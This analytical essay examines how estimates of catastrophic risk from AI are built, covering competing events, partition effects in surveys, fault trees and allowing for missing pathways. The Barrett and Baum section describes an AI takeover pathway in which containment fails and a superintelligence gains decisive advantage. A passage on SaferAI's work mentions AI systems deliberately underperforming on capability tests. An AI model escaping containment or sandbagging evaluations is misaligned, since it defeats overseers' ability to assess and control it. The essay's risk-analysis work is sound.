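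Bates added alignment and the other catastrophes together and does not report a run with only one of them, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% comes from alignment. He expected the other catastrophes to be unimportant, but found that quite a lot of the probability had moved to outcomes such as nuclear war and totalitarian rule. The possibilities range from all 3.1 points having moved to those outcomes, which would leave humanity no safer than before, to alignment having removed nearly a third of the danger from out-of-control AI. The experiment with dates does not separate the two effects either, because a later invention gives both alignment and a totalitarian regime more time. Two more runs, each with only one competitor, would separate them in the way that the rows of the table above do.

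Bates's model may also double count alignment research, because it includes alignment in two places. Carlsmith's chain covers the case where alignment turns out to be so easy that nobody has to work at it, and a separate competing event covers the case where it is difficult but possible. A respondent who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% had probably already considered that researchers might solve the problem in time. If so, adding alignment as a competing event reduces that 10% for research the respondent had already counted, just as the extra shutdown step did in the earlier takeover example.

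Bates acknowledges other weaknesses in his model. He treats alignment as a single event, though it might come in stages, and assumes that progress depends on time, though money or expertise might matter more. He also leaves out how governments would respond to the danger. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and he assumed that people who gave no date for alignment thought it impossible. He considers his model better suited than Carlsmith's to questions with a deadline, but not better in general. In a rough extra version, he let humanity escape if researchers found a reliable test for misaligned AI early enough, and the estimated risk fell considerably further. The 6.7% figure therefore depends heavily on whether humanity needs to achieve alignment in time or only a reliable test for misalignment.

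### Attributing a catastrophe to a cause

Competing events are harder to handle when a catastrophe doesn't clearly belong to one cause, which is often the case. If two countries race to build advanced AI, and one side's fear of losing leads to a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers, an analyst could count this under AI, war, or both.

Say there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI without a war, a 2% chance of a catastrophic war caused by an AI race, and a 1% chance of a catastrophic war with no connection to AI. If only one of these can happen, the total chance of catastrophe is 7% however the analyst categorizes them.

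| Where the AI-race war goes | AI | War | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| Under war | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Under both | 6% | 3% | 9% |

The AI-race war can reasonably be counted under both AI and war, because preventing either one would prevent it. Removing AI would lower the risk by 6 points, and removing war would lower it by 3. Both figures are useful to someone deciding what to work on, but adding them counts the AI-race war twice, so the 9% total overstates the chance of catastrophe. Some surveys make this error more likely by asking whether AI would be a contributing factor.

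Published estimates draw the line between risk from AI and risk from war in different places. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the AI race as one of four sources of risk from AI, so a war that grew out of such a race would naturally count as a risk from AI. *Great power conflict*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe "directly due to war" in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. That range would seem to cover the same war. Anyone adding it to an estimate for AI should first check whether the AI estimate already includes such a war.

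The word "directly" also excludes indirect risks, which a commenter on the EA Forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues make up most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons. A war that didn't kill everyone could still wreck international cooperation or lead to the release of biological weapons, making other catastrophes more likely. Rufibach and colleagues quote a definition of competing events that covers such a war, since it includes events that fundamentally change the probability of the one under study. A war could lower the AI figure by ending AI development for good, or raise it by making the survivors more reckless. For example, if the risk from AI is 10% without a great war and 15% after one, and there is a 25% chance that a war comes first, the AI figure is about 11.3%.

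Sienicki and Sienicki caution that an analyst who says an AI-caused catastrophe led to a later, permanent disaster has to explain how. For example, an AI-driven cyberattack might kill millions of people in 2040, and a pandemic might kill everyone else in 2060. AI would be at least partly responsible for the extinction if the attack had destroyed the hospitals and laboratories that would have stopped the pandemic, but not if the pandemic would have killed everyone anyway.

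Forecasts for separate causes can add up to more than the all-cause total, even when every disaster has a single clear cause. A commenter on *some global catastrophic risk estimates* notes that forecasters on the site Metaculus estimate whether a given kind of global catastrophe will happen by 2100, not whether it will happen first. A nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would both count, so the probabilities can overlap. This can happen with any disaster that leaves survivors, but not with extinction, which can happen only once.

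### Gross and net risk

AI might also prevent catastrophes. Its gross risk is the probability of a catastrophe through AI pathways. Its net risk is the change it makes to the probability of catastrophe from all causes, so one can be high while the other is low.

Suppose that AI pathways carry a 5% risk. Without AI, other causes would carry 6%, but AI reduces this to 4%, perhaps by helping doctors to detect pandemics early. If the two are independent, the all-cause total with AI is

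1 − (0.95 × 0.96) = 0.088, or 8.8%.

The gross risk from AI is 5%, but building it raises total risk by a net of only 2.8 points, from 6% to 8.8%. To keep the total at 6%, AI would have to cut the other risks to about 1%. If it removed them completely, the total would be 5%, all of it from AI, which is slightly lower than the 6% without AI.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects an aligned superintelligence to remove nearly all other existential dangers. He uses estimates for this century by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gave unaligned AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen human-made dangers combine to about 8%. The total risk depends on the order of events. It is 10% if AI comes first and aligned AI removes the other dangers, but 1 − (0.92 × 0.90), or 17.2%, if humanity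 has to get through the other dangers first. The risk from AI alone is lower in the second case, at 9.2%, because in some futures another catastrophe happens before AI arrives. Comparing only the AI figures would therefore favour the order with the higher total risk.

McAleese objects to hurrying mainly because it leaves less time for alignment research. He guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, bringing AI forward by more than about seven years would cancel out the benefit of having it first.

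McAleese also weighs a year's delay against the other risks that accumulate during it. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, roughly 1/300 of the one-point reduction he supposes a year of alignment research would bring. The risk from newer technologies is harder to judge. He suggests that speeding up AI might reduce the total risk if these technologies are more dangerous than AI, but a decision about timing depends on how much risk they add each year. Spread evenly over a century, their 8% risk is about 0.08 points a year, still far less than one point. On these numbers, delay would be the wrong choice only if a particular technology were about to become very dangerous, or if a year of alignment research reduced risk much less than McAleese estimates. He describes that estimate as very uncertain.

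Net risk is harder to estimate than gross risk because it requires a second forecast, for a world without AI. Ord's figures cannot simply serve as that forecast, because they are for a century in which AI may well arrive. His estimate for engineered pandemics, for example, may already allow for AI that helps people to design a virus or to stop one. A pandemic designed with AI could also be counted in both the 5% and the 4% of the earlier example. The safest method is to estimate the total risk from all causes with AI and without it, then subtract the second figure from the first.

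## How a list of pathways changes the probabilities people give

Experiments since the 1970s have found that the choice of categories affects the probability people give each one. An analyst who adds gradual loss of control to a list of takeover, misuse and war can keep the three existing probabilities fixed and calculate a new total. People who see the longer list for the first time have no earlier estimates to keep fixed, so the added category can change the probabilities they give the other three.

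### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how a list of causes changes the probabilities people give. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to divide 100 starting failures among the branches. Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Their instructions included a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

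A student who noticed the omission would put the missing causes under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Those who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.0%. The same three researchers published these figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), along with results for professional mechanics.

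| Who saw the shorter tree | Missing branches | "All other problems" should have been | They gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People moved most of the probability of the removed branches to the remaining ones. Among students, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

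The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That is a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. But the groups of mechanics were small, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

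Since the answers had to add up to 100, these results show only how people divided the failures. In a second study, the researchers also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a shorter tree gave lower answers than those who saw the full tree.

A list of AI pathways could have the same two effects. Suppose a person would give takeover 5%, misuse 2%, war 1% and gradual loss 4% if the list named all four. If it named only the first three and "everything else", the leftover category should get 4%. Someone who moved only 16% of the missing probability there, as the students did, would give it about 0.6%, and the sum would fall from 12% to 8.6%. Dung objected that an analyst cannot easily choose a probability for a leftover category. The fault-tree results suggest that the probability people choose will often be too low.

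### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

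Now suppose someone "unpacks" A by naming its parts, A₁ and A₂. The theory's main assumption is that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make those possibilities seem more important. Considering each part separately can increase the support further.

For example, suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has a support of 9. The judged risk is 1/10, or 10%. If naming takeover, misuse and gradual loss raises the support for catastrophe to 1.5, the judged risk rises to 1.5/10.5, or 14.3%. If naming ways of surviving, such as a ban or successful alignment, instead raises the support for survival from 9 to 12, the judged risk falls to 1/13, or 7.7%. Naming both sets gives 1.5/13.5, or 11.1%. The estimate changes in all three cases even though the person has learned nothing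 new about AI.

The fault-tree experiment fits this account. Students gave a total of 46.8% to four entries on the full tree, but 14.0% when the shorter tree grouped the same causes under "All other problems".

The theory also implies that the probabilities people give for an event and its opposite will add up to 100%, while those they give for three or more alternatives, judged one at a time, will usually add up to more. A person who considers takeover alone compares a specific story with a vague "anything else", which makes takeover seem more likely. Each of the other pathways gets the same advantage when it is judged alone. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking in how many of 1,000 possible futures each catastrophe happens might therefore reduce the excess, though someone would have to test this for AI.

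Unpacking sometimes has little effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the fault tree changed people's answers only slightly, whereas presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. Unpacking can also lower the probability people give. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that people may judge a category less likely when the description names unusual examples of it. A list that began with the most unusual ways for AI to kill everyone could therefore make extinction seem less likely than a question with no list would.

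### The pull towards equal shares

Part of the effect may come from the number of categories alone. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. In five studies, they found this "partition dependence" for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

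The wording of a question can suggest a partition, or a way of dividing up the possibilities, without listing any categories. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, which gives a starting point of 50%. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 14%. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several of the original experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. The median answer was 23.75% for the yes-or-no wording and 15% for the seven-day wording.

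The effect persisted when participants had some relevant information. Participants read part of a recommendation letter for one of ten job candidates and estimated the chance that this candidate would get the offer. The median estimate was 70% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten. In another weather question, the event covered five of the seven days, so thinking about separate days should have raised the estimate, and the median did rise, from 60% to 71%.

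Most of the effects were smaller than in the original experiments. The wording did not reliably change answers to a question about a company's share price or choices between a certain payment and a larger, uncertain one. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful and say the effect depends more on context than they had expected.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of what a person believes and equal shares. In a simple version,

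judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × equal share,

where *w* is the weight on equal shares. If the wording fully determines which partition people use, the average answers in the replication imply a weight of about 15% for the Sunday question, 31% for the job offer and only 4% for the company.

Suppose the weight is 10% and a person's underlying belief is that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The person would give a different answer each time if asked in three different ways.

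| Outcomes on the list | Equal share for catastrophe | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 9.5% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe; no catastrophe | 80% | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe; four ways of surviving | 20% | 6.5% |

The last two differ by a factor of almost two, although the person's belief is the same. An analyst who lists many disasters and one who lists many survival routes could each get answers that support their own view of the problem.

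This pull is not obviously irrational. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people estimate a probability by bringing cases to mind and combining them with an initial assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. Someone who imagines ten futures, none of them catastrophic, should not conclude that catastrophe is impossible. If the initial assumption counts as one extra case for each of two outcomes, their estimate is 1/12, or about 8%. After 100 such futures, it would be 1/102, or about 1%. This matches the finding that knowledge weakens the effect, and it suggests that the effect could be strong for AI extinction, where nobody has past cases to recall.

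Financial incentives don't seem to remove partition dependence either. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found it in a laboratory market and in a market on basketball and football results that ran for several weeks. They also found signs of it in bets on economic statistics and horse races. The racing data covered 6.3 million starts, and according to Caltech, bettors rated long shots as more likely to win when fewer horses were running. A long shot might really have a better chance in a small field, but the researchers argue that no single alternative theory explains all four sets of results. Prices in a market like Manifold's, which lists many possible reasons for a good AI outcome, may therefore depend partly on how its creator divided up the reasons.

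### Why the missing branches disappeared

People may have given "all other problems" too low a probability because they failed to think of the missing causes, which psychologists call an availability effect. They may also have read the remaining branches more broadly. A driver who sees no ignition branch could reasonably put a bad electrical connection under "battery". Or people may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the most important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) designed an experiment to separate these explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately recorded which causes people could think of themselves.

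The original results give some evidence against each explanation. If availability fully explained the results, adding detail to a branch should have made its causes much easier to remember and raised its share, but adding detail had only a small effect. If people were relying only on the diagram's credibility, mechanics should have been able to ignore it and use their own experience. They did somewhat better than the students but still gave "all other problems" less than half of what they should have.

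Equal shares cannot explain everything either. The causes that the shorter tree omitted, together with "all other problems", made up four of the seven categories on the full tree (57%) but only one of four on the shorter tree (25%). People who ignored everything they knew about cars and divided the probability equally among the categories would therefore have lowered their answer by 32 percentage points. The two groups of students lowered theirs by 33 and 38 points, even though their uneven answers show that they used some knowledge. Equal shares could explain the mechanics' drop of 23 points, but only if the mechanics gave equal shares a weight of about 70%.

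Fox and Clemen found that availability, ambiguous categories and people's guesses about what the experimenter wanted could not fully account for partition dependence. Several causes probably contribute to it.

For AI risk, it matters why a list changes the probabilities people give. Someone who had never considered gradual disempowerment may have learned something if they give a higher total after seeing it on a list. They probably haven't if their total rises because the analyst split "misuse" into "biological misuse" and "other misuse". If the list omits gradual disempowerment and someone counts it under takeover, their takeover figure will be higher, but their total may still be accurate.

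### Evidence from questions about AI

No experiment seems to have given people longer and shorter lists of pathways to extinction from AI and compared their answers, so applying the results about cars and weather to such lists is an inference. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The organisers randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

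| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers who considered only loss of control gave higher probabilities, on average, than those who considered AI advances in general. The 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, and a smaller survey in 2022 found a gap in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%).

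Naming a specific mechanism may have made extinction easier to imagine, as support theory suggests. But some researchers may have assumed that control would be lost and estimated the chance that this would lead to extinction, a conditional probability that could well be higher. AI Impacts emphasises that the answers were similar across the versions, with medians of 5% or 10%. That is a fair reading for judging whether AI researchers take the risk seriously, but it is less reassuring for someone comparing a 5% estimate with a 10% one.

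The same survey also asked researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome from human-level AI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the direct question about extinction. This category is at least as broad as extinction, and the estimate was conditional on human-level AI existing, so the figure should, if anything, have been higher. A tendency to answer closer to equal shares would explain the difference, because an equal share is 20% with five outcomes and 50% with two. However, the gap was much smaller in 2022, when the corresponding means were 14% and 15.7%.

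Other features of a question can affect estimates far more than its list of outcomes does. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some very unlikely events as examples.

### Splitting a question into steps

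Listing pathways divides a catastrophe into alternatives, whereas Carlsmith's method divides it into steps that must all happen. Critics of the multiple-stage fallacy expect dividing it into steps to make estimates too low. Researchers can use events with known outcomes to test whether either kind of splitting makes forecasts more accurate, but they have seldom done so. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted by the pseudonymous forecasting writer niplav (2024), noted that few studies had compared split forecasts with direct ones.

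In most of the exceptions in the review, splitting helped. Forecasters who extended a series of past figures did better when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately, and when they judged the effects of several special events one by one. These tasks have little in common with multiplying the probabilities of unprecedented events. According to the review, splitting can also reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people out. Carlsmith's steps are unfamiliar, but so is the catastrophe itself, so this warning does not show which is easier to judge.

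niplav ran a small test on a language model, using GPT-4 and 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training. One set of instructions asked for a probability and nothing else. The other told the model to list the conditions needed for a "yes", estimate each one given the earlier ones, and multiply. The direct forecasts had an average log score of −0.439 and the multiplied ones −0.206, where 0 would be perfect. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave the actual outcome a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 64% when it answered directly and 81% when it multiplied.

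That is a large improvement, and niplav had expected the opposite. But the direct instructions also prevented the model from writing out any reasoning, so the improvement may have come from thinking for longer. niplav suspects that multiplying did push the forecasts towards zero, but that the extra thought more than made up for it. A fairer comparison would let the model reason freely before giving a direct answer. Also, if most of the 100 events did not happen, a method that made every forecast too low would still have scored well. For a rare catastrophe, the same bias could turn a 5% risk into 0.5% and hardly affect the score unless the catastrophe occurred.

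### One total or several parts

The pull towards equal shares has a different effect when someone estimates a total directly than when they build it from parts. Suppose a person's beliefs match the four-pathway example, with a total of 11.5%, and every yes-or-no question pulls their answer a tenth of the way towards 50%. Asked only about the total, they would answer 15.4%. Asked about each pathway separately, they would answer 9.5% for takeover, 6.8% for misuse, 5.9% for war and 8.6% for gradual loss, which combine to about 27%. The combined figure is higher because the pull acts four times instead of once, and it raises the least likely pathways most.

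In a chain of conditions, the pull toward 50% would make a high estimate less likely. Applying it to each of Carlsmith's six premises lowers their product only from 5.1% to 4.7%, because some premises rise and others fall. Applying it to a single direct question about the same catastrophe would raise the estimate from 5.1% to 9.6%. This may be another reason why the superforecasters' probability for all six premises together was higher than the product of their medians for the separate premises.

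Someone who gives one total therefore risks overlooking pathways that nobody has named, as the people with the shorter fault trees did. Someone who estimates each pathway separately is less likely to forget the named ones, but may overestimate each of them and leave too little for "everything else". These errors push the total in opposite directions and may not cancel out.

Asking about the same events with some entries merged can reveal the problem. If a person gives misuse 2% and war 1%, and thinks they are independent, they should give "misuse or war" about 3%. The person with the 10% pull would instead give 6.8% and 5.9%, which combine to 12.3%, but only 7.7% for the merged entry. Nothing about AI could explain that difference, so the person would have to revise at least one answer. Asking about the merged entry first, or putting the two versions to different people, works best because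 someone who remembers their separate answers can add them up.

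## Checking a model for missing pathways

Merging two entries on a list can reveal inconsistencies in someone's probabilities, but not a missing pathway. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft have the same problem, because their calculations leave out any accident that nobody thought of. They have developed ways to look for omissions and to allow for the ones they can't find.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

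The trees in the car experiments were simplified fault trees, a standard engineering tool. A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes two main types of gate that connect the failures. The outcome above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens, and the outcome above an OR gate happens if anything below it does. The lowest entries are basic events, to which engineers can give a probability, and undeveloped events, whose causes they have not analysed because they lack data or because those causes are outside the scope they set for the study.

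A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but wouldn't if any one of them were missing. Suppose AI causes a catastrophe if a powerful system is misaligned and oversight fails, or if terrorists use AI to design a pathogen and medical defences fail. This tree has two minimal cut sets, one for each pair of events. Misalignment, failed oversight and a pathogen together would also cause the catastrophe, but that combination isn't minimal because the pathogen is unnecessary. A missing pathway is a missing minimal cut set. Adding an unnecessary condition to a cut set usually makes its estimated probability too low.

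The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from the US Electric Power Research Institute teaches engineers to check that a fault tree is correct using its cut sets, the combinations of events that lead to the top event in the tree. Engineers can ask whether each combination would really cause the top event. This exposes mistakes in the listed combinations, but someone still has to think of any that are missing.

### Known and unknown omissions

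*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) is guidance for the US nuclear regulator on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). It separates uncertainty about a model's numbers and methods from "completeness uncertainty", which concerns risks the model does not account for. Analysts know about some of these omissions but not others. For example, they may know that they have no earthquake model for a plant, or may have chosen to leave out fires started by earthquakes because they expect these to add negligible risk. They may also know that ageing equipment and poor management matter but have no agreed way to include them.

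If the plant's operator knows that the model omits something, they can extend the model or carry out a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item is too small to matter. An analyst of AI risk could do the same for war. If the chance of a great war over AI is at most 10%, and the chance that such a war causes the catastrophe is also at most 10%, leaving war out lowers the total by at most 1 percentage point. The other three pathways in the running example add up to 10.6%, so the total with war is at most 11.6%.

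Nobody can do this for a pathway they have not thought of. For unknown omissions, the nuclear guidance recommends other methods, such as safety margins, monitoring and corrective action. Monitoring and corrective action help less with extinction because nobody could correct anything afterwards, but smaller AI accidents might still reveal a pathway in time.

The Space Shuttle's risk assessment identified only a small fraction of the risk that early flights turned out to carry, according to Everett and Dezfuli's *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018). In 1986, hot gas leaked past a seal in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets and struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. In 2003, *Columbia* broke up on re-entry because foam from its external tank had punctured a wing. In both accidents, one part damaged another in a way that had little to do with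 how the designers meant them to work together. Everett and Dezfuli say that overlooked accidents typically involve such interactions or organisational problems. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, in which separate harms make one another worse, involves a similar kind of interaction.

Everett and Dezfuli propose adding "unknown causes" to the tree through an OR gate. If the unknown causes are independent of the known ones, their probability is

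P(unknown) = [P(total) − P(known)] / [1 − P(known)].

If the known causes carry a 10% risk and the engineer believes the total is 30%, the unknown causes carry about 22%. The engineer bases the total on experience with similar systems. For example, launch vehicles have never become much more reliable than about one failure in 200 launches, so an engineer who calculates one in 5,000 for a new design has good reason to suspect that the calculation leaves out some causes of failure.

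If someone's four AI pathways give a combined risk of 11.5%, but they believe the total risk is 20%, the formula implies a 9.6% risk from unknown pathways. There is no record of similar civilisations to support the 20%, so the formula can only show what the person's two guesses imply about unknown pathways. This is still useful, because people in the car experiments gave so little probability to "all other problems".

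### Barrett and Baum's tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one AI pathway. An AI improves itself, or builds better successors, until it becomes a superintelligence. It then gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- A superintelligence can arise through this kind of self-improvement.
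- People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Below these conditions, the tree branches into alternatives. For example, a seed AI could be a computer emulation of a human brain or one of several new designs. Barrett and Baum added an "other" entry at many of these branches, including one for other types of seed AI and one for other reasons why attempts to make its goals safe might fail.

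All of these leftover entries belong to the single pathway that the tree models. The tree leaves out misuse, war and gradual loss of control, and Barrett and Baum acknowledge that they set other AI scenarios aside. They also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so disempowerment alone does not count as the tree's endpoint. They give no probabilities, but anyone who added them to the tree would get an estimate for that one pathway only.

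Where Barrett and Baum did not know how conditions connect, they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during training, and anything else. Suppose that each kind has a 40% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one kind is sufficient, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely would get about 45%. Better evidence about how often each measure fails would not show whether the gate should be AND or OR.

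Checking the cut sets also reveals an inconsistency. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence joins these conditions with "and". Using "and" fits their definition of containment better, because a superintelligence that people have contained has no decisive advantage. If the limits have an 80% chance of failing and containment of the superintelligence has an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 90% with "or" and 40% with "and".

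### Quantitative models since 2025

Barrett and Baum left the numerical estimates to later researchers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a risk model should trace the steps from a hazard to the harm and then estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario. They found that most work on AI did these two tasks separately. Published scenarios tended to cover one area, such as cyberattacks, and usually left out some of the steps between hazard and harm. Researchers also tended to estimate whatever they had measurements for, so a pathway could be missing because nobody had a test for it.

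Much the same team, from the organisation SaferAI, developed a method for filling this gap. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested it on cyberattacks, which they classify by attacker, target and type of attack. This gives 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail, so they choose a few. They favour attacks with a historical record and drop implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded military targets. For each chosen scenario, experts estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage.

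Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks and could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of self-spreading program. They think this may be acceptable because they look only 12 months ahead, when new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. That defence would not work for extinction, because it has no historical record and most estimates of its risk cover decades.

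They do not estimate total risk either, because the detail needed for credible estimates limited how much they could cover. To compare a scenario with a safety limit for a whole category of attacks, they suggest first working out how the scenario relates to the category. If the scenario accounts for a tenth of the category's expected damage, a limit of $1 billion for the category becomes $100 million for the scenario. But the analyst has to estimate that share, which requires some idea of how much the model leaves out.

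Adding detail to a model can create omissions. An expert who estimates whether a hostile state could break into a network can draw on everything they know about break-ins. If the analyst divides the question into specific methods, the expert's answers cover only the methods listed. Murray and colleagues also warn that if tests underestimate what AI systems can do, perhaps because a system deliberately performs badly, the risk estimates for every scenario will be too low.

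In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk, because each covers just part of the range of possible scenarios. A lower bound can help with comparing safety measures, but is much less useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough. They added that nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. As with Dung's lower limit, the estimate is a true lower bound only if the numbers for the included scenarios are not too high.

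Jackson and colleagues also describe a more systematic way to look for hazards than starting with familiar scenarios. Analysts go through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its environment allows it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, and examine how each could contribute to harm, alone or in combination. Murray and colleagues think this could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Analysts could use this search to find candidates and keep detailed modelling for the few they cannot rule out with a bounding analysis.

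### Allowing for a model that may be wrong

A lower bound gives no indication of how much higher the risk might be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a correction. They point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability is

total = P(model sound) × risk if sound + P(model unsound) × risk if unsound.

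Suppose a model gives a 5% risk of extinction and an analyst is 80% confident that the model is right. If the risk is 15% when the model is wrong, the overall risk is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 7%. If the risk is 1% when the model is wrong, the overall risk is 4.2%.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into flaws in its theory, its model and its calculations. An analyst might be 95% sure that the theory is adequate, 85% sure that the model is adequate if the theory is, and 99% sure that the calculations are correct. Multiplying these gives about an 80% chance that all three are sound.

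A missing pathway is a flaw in the model. In 1954, American scientists tested a nuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to explode with a force of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15, and the fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman. The designers were experts who understood the relevant physics and knew that the stakes were high, but their model had left out a reaction involving the bomb's lithium-7 that greatly increased the force of the explosion.

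One objection to the correction is that its last number, the risk if the model is unsound, is a guess. Grossi's doubts about estimating unknown survival routes also apply to it. Ord and colleagues agree that this number is the hardest to estimate, but argue that even crude values can change how people should read a risk calculation. Reporting an uncorrected 5% also means guessing that the risk would still be 5% if the model were unsound. An analyst who doesn't want to guess can report the whole range. With 80% confidence in the model, the total risk is between 4% and 24%, because the risk if the model is unsound can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

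The analyst can also work backwards from a decision. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. In the AI example, keeping the total risk below 10% requires the risk if the model is unsound to be below 30%. It may be easier to decide whether that risk is below 30% than to estimate it exactly.

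Another objection is that a flawed model could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. Ord and colleagues reply that their argument concerns extremely low estimates, where almost any alternative is higher. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000, then the total risk is about one in a million. This reply is much weaker for an estimate of 5%, which a better model could easily lower.

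Whether doubts about the model should raise or lower the risk estimate depends partly on the reason for them. If the only possible flaw is a missing pathway to catastrophe, and the overall probabilities already in the model stay fixed, the risk if the model is unsound cannot be below 5%. A figure of 1% makes sense only if the model may also lack a way of surviving or some of its probabilities may be too high.

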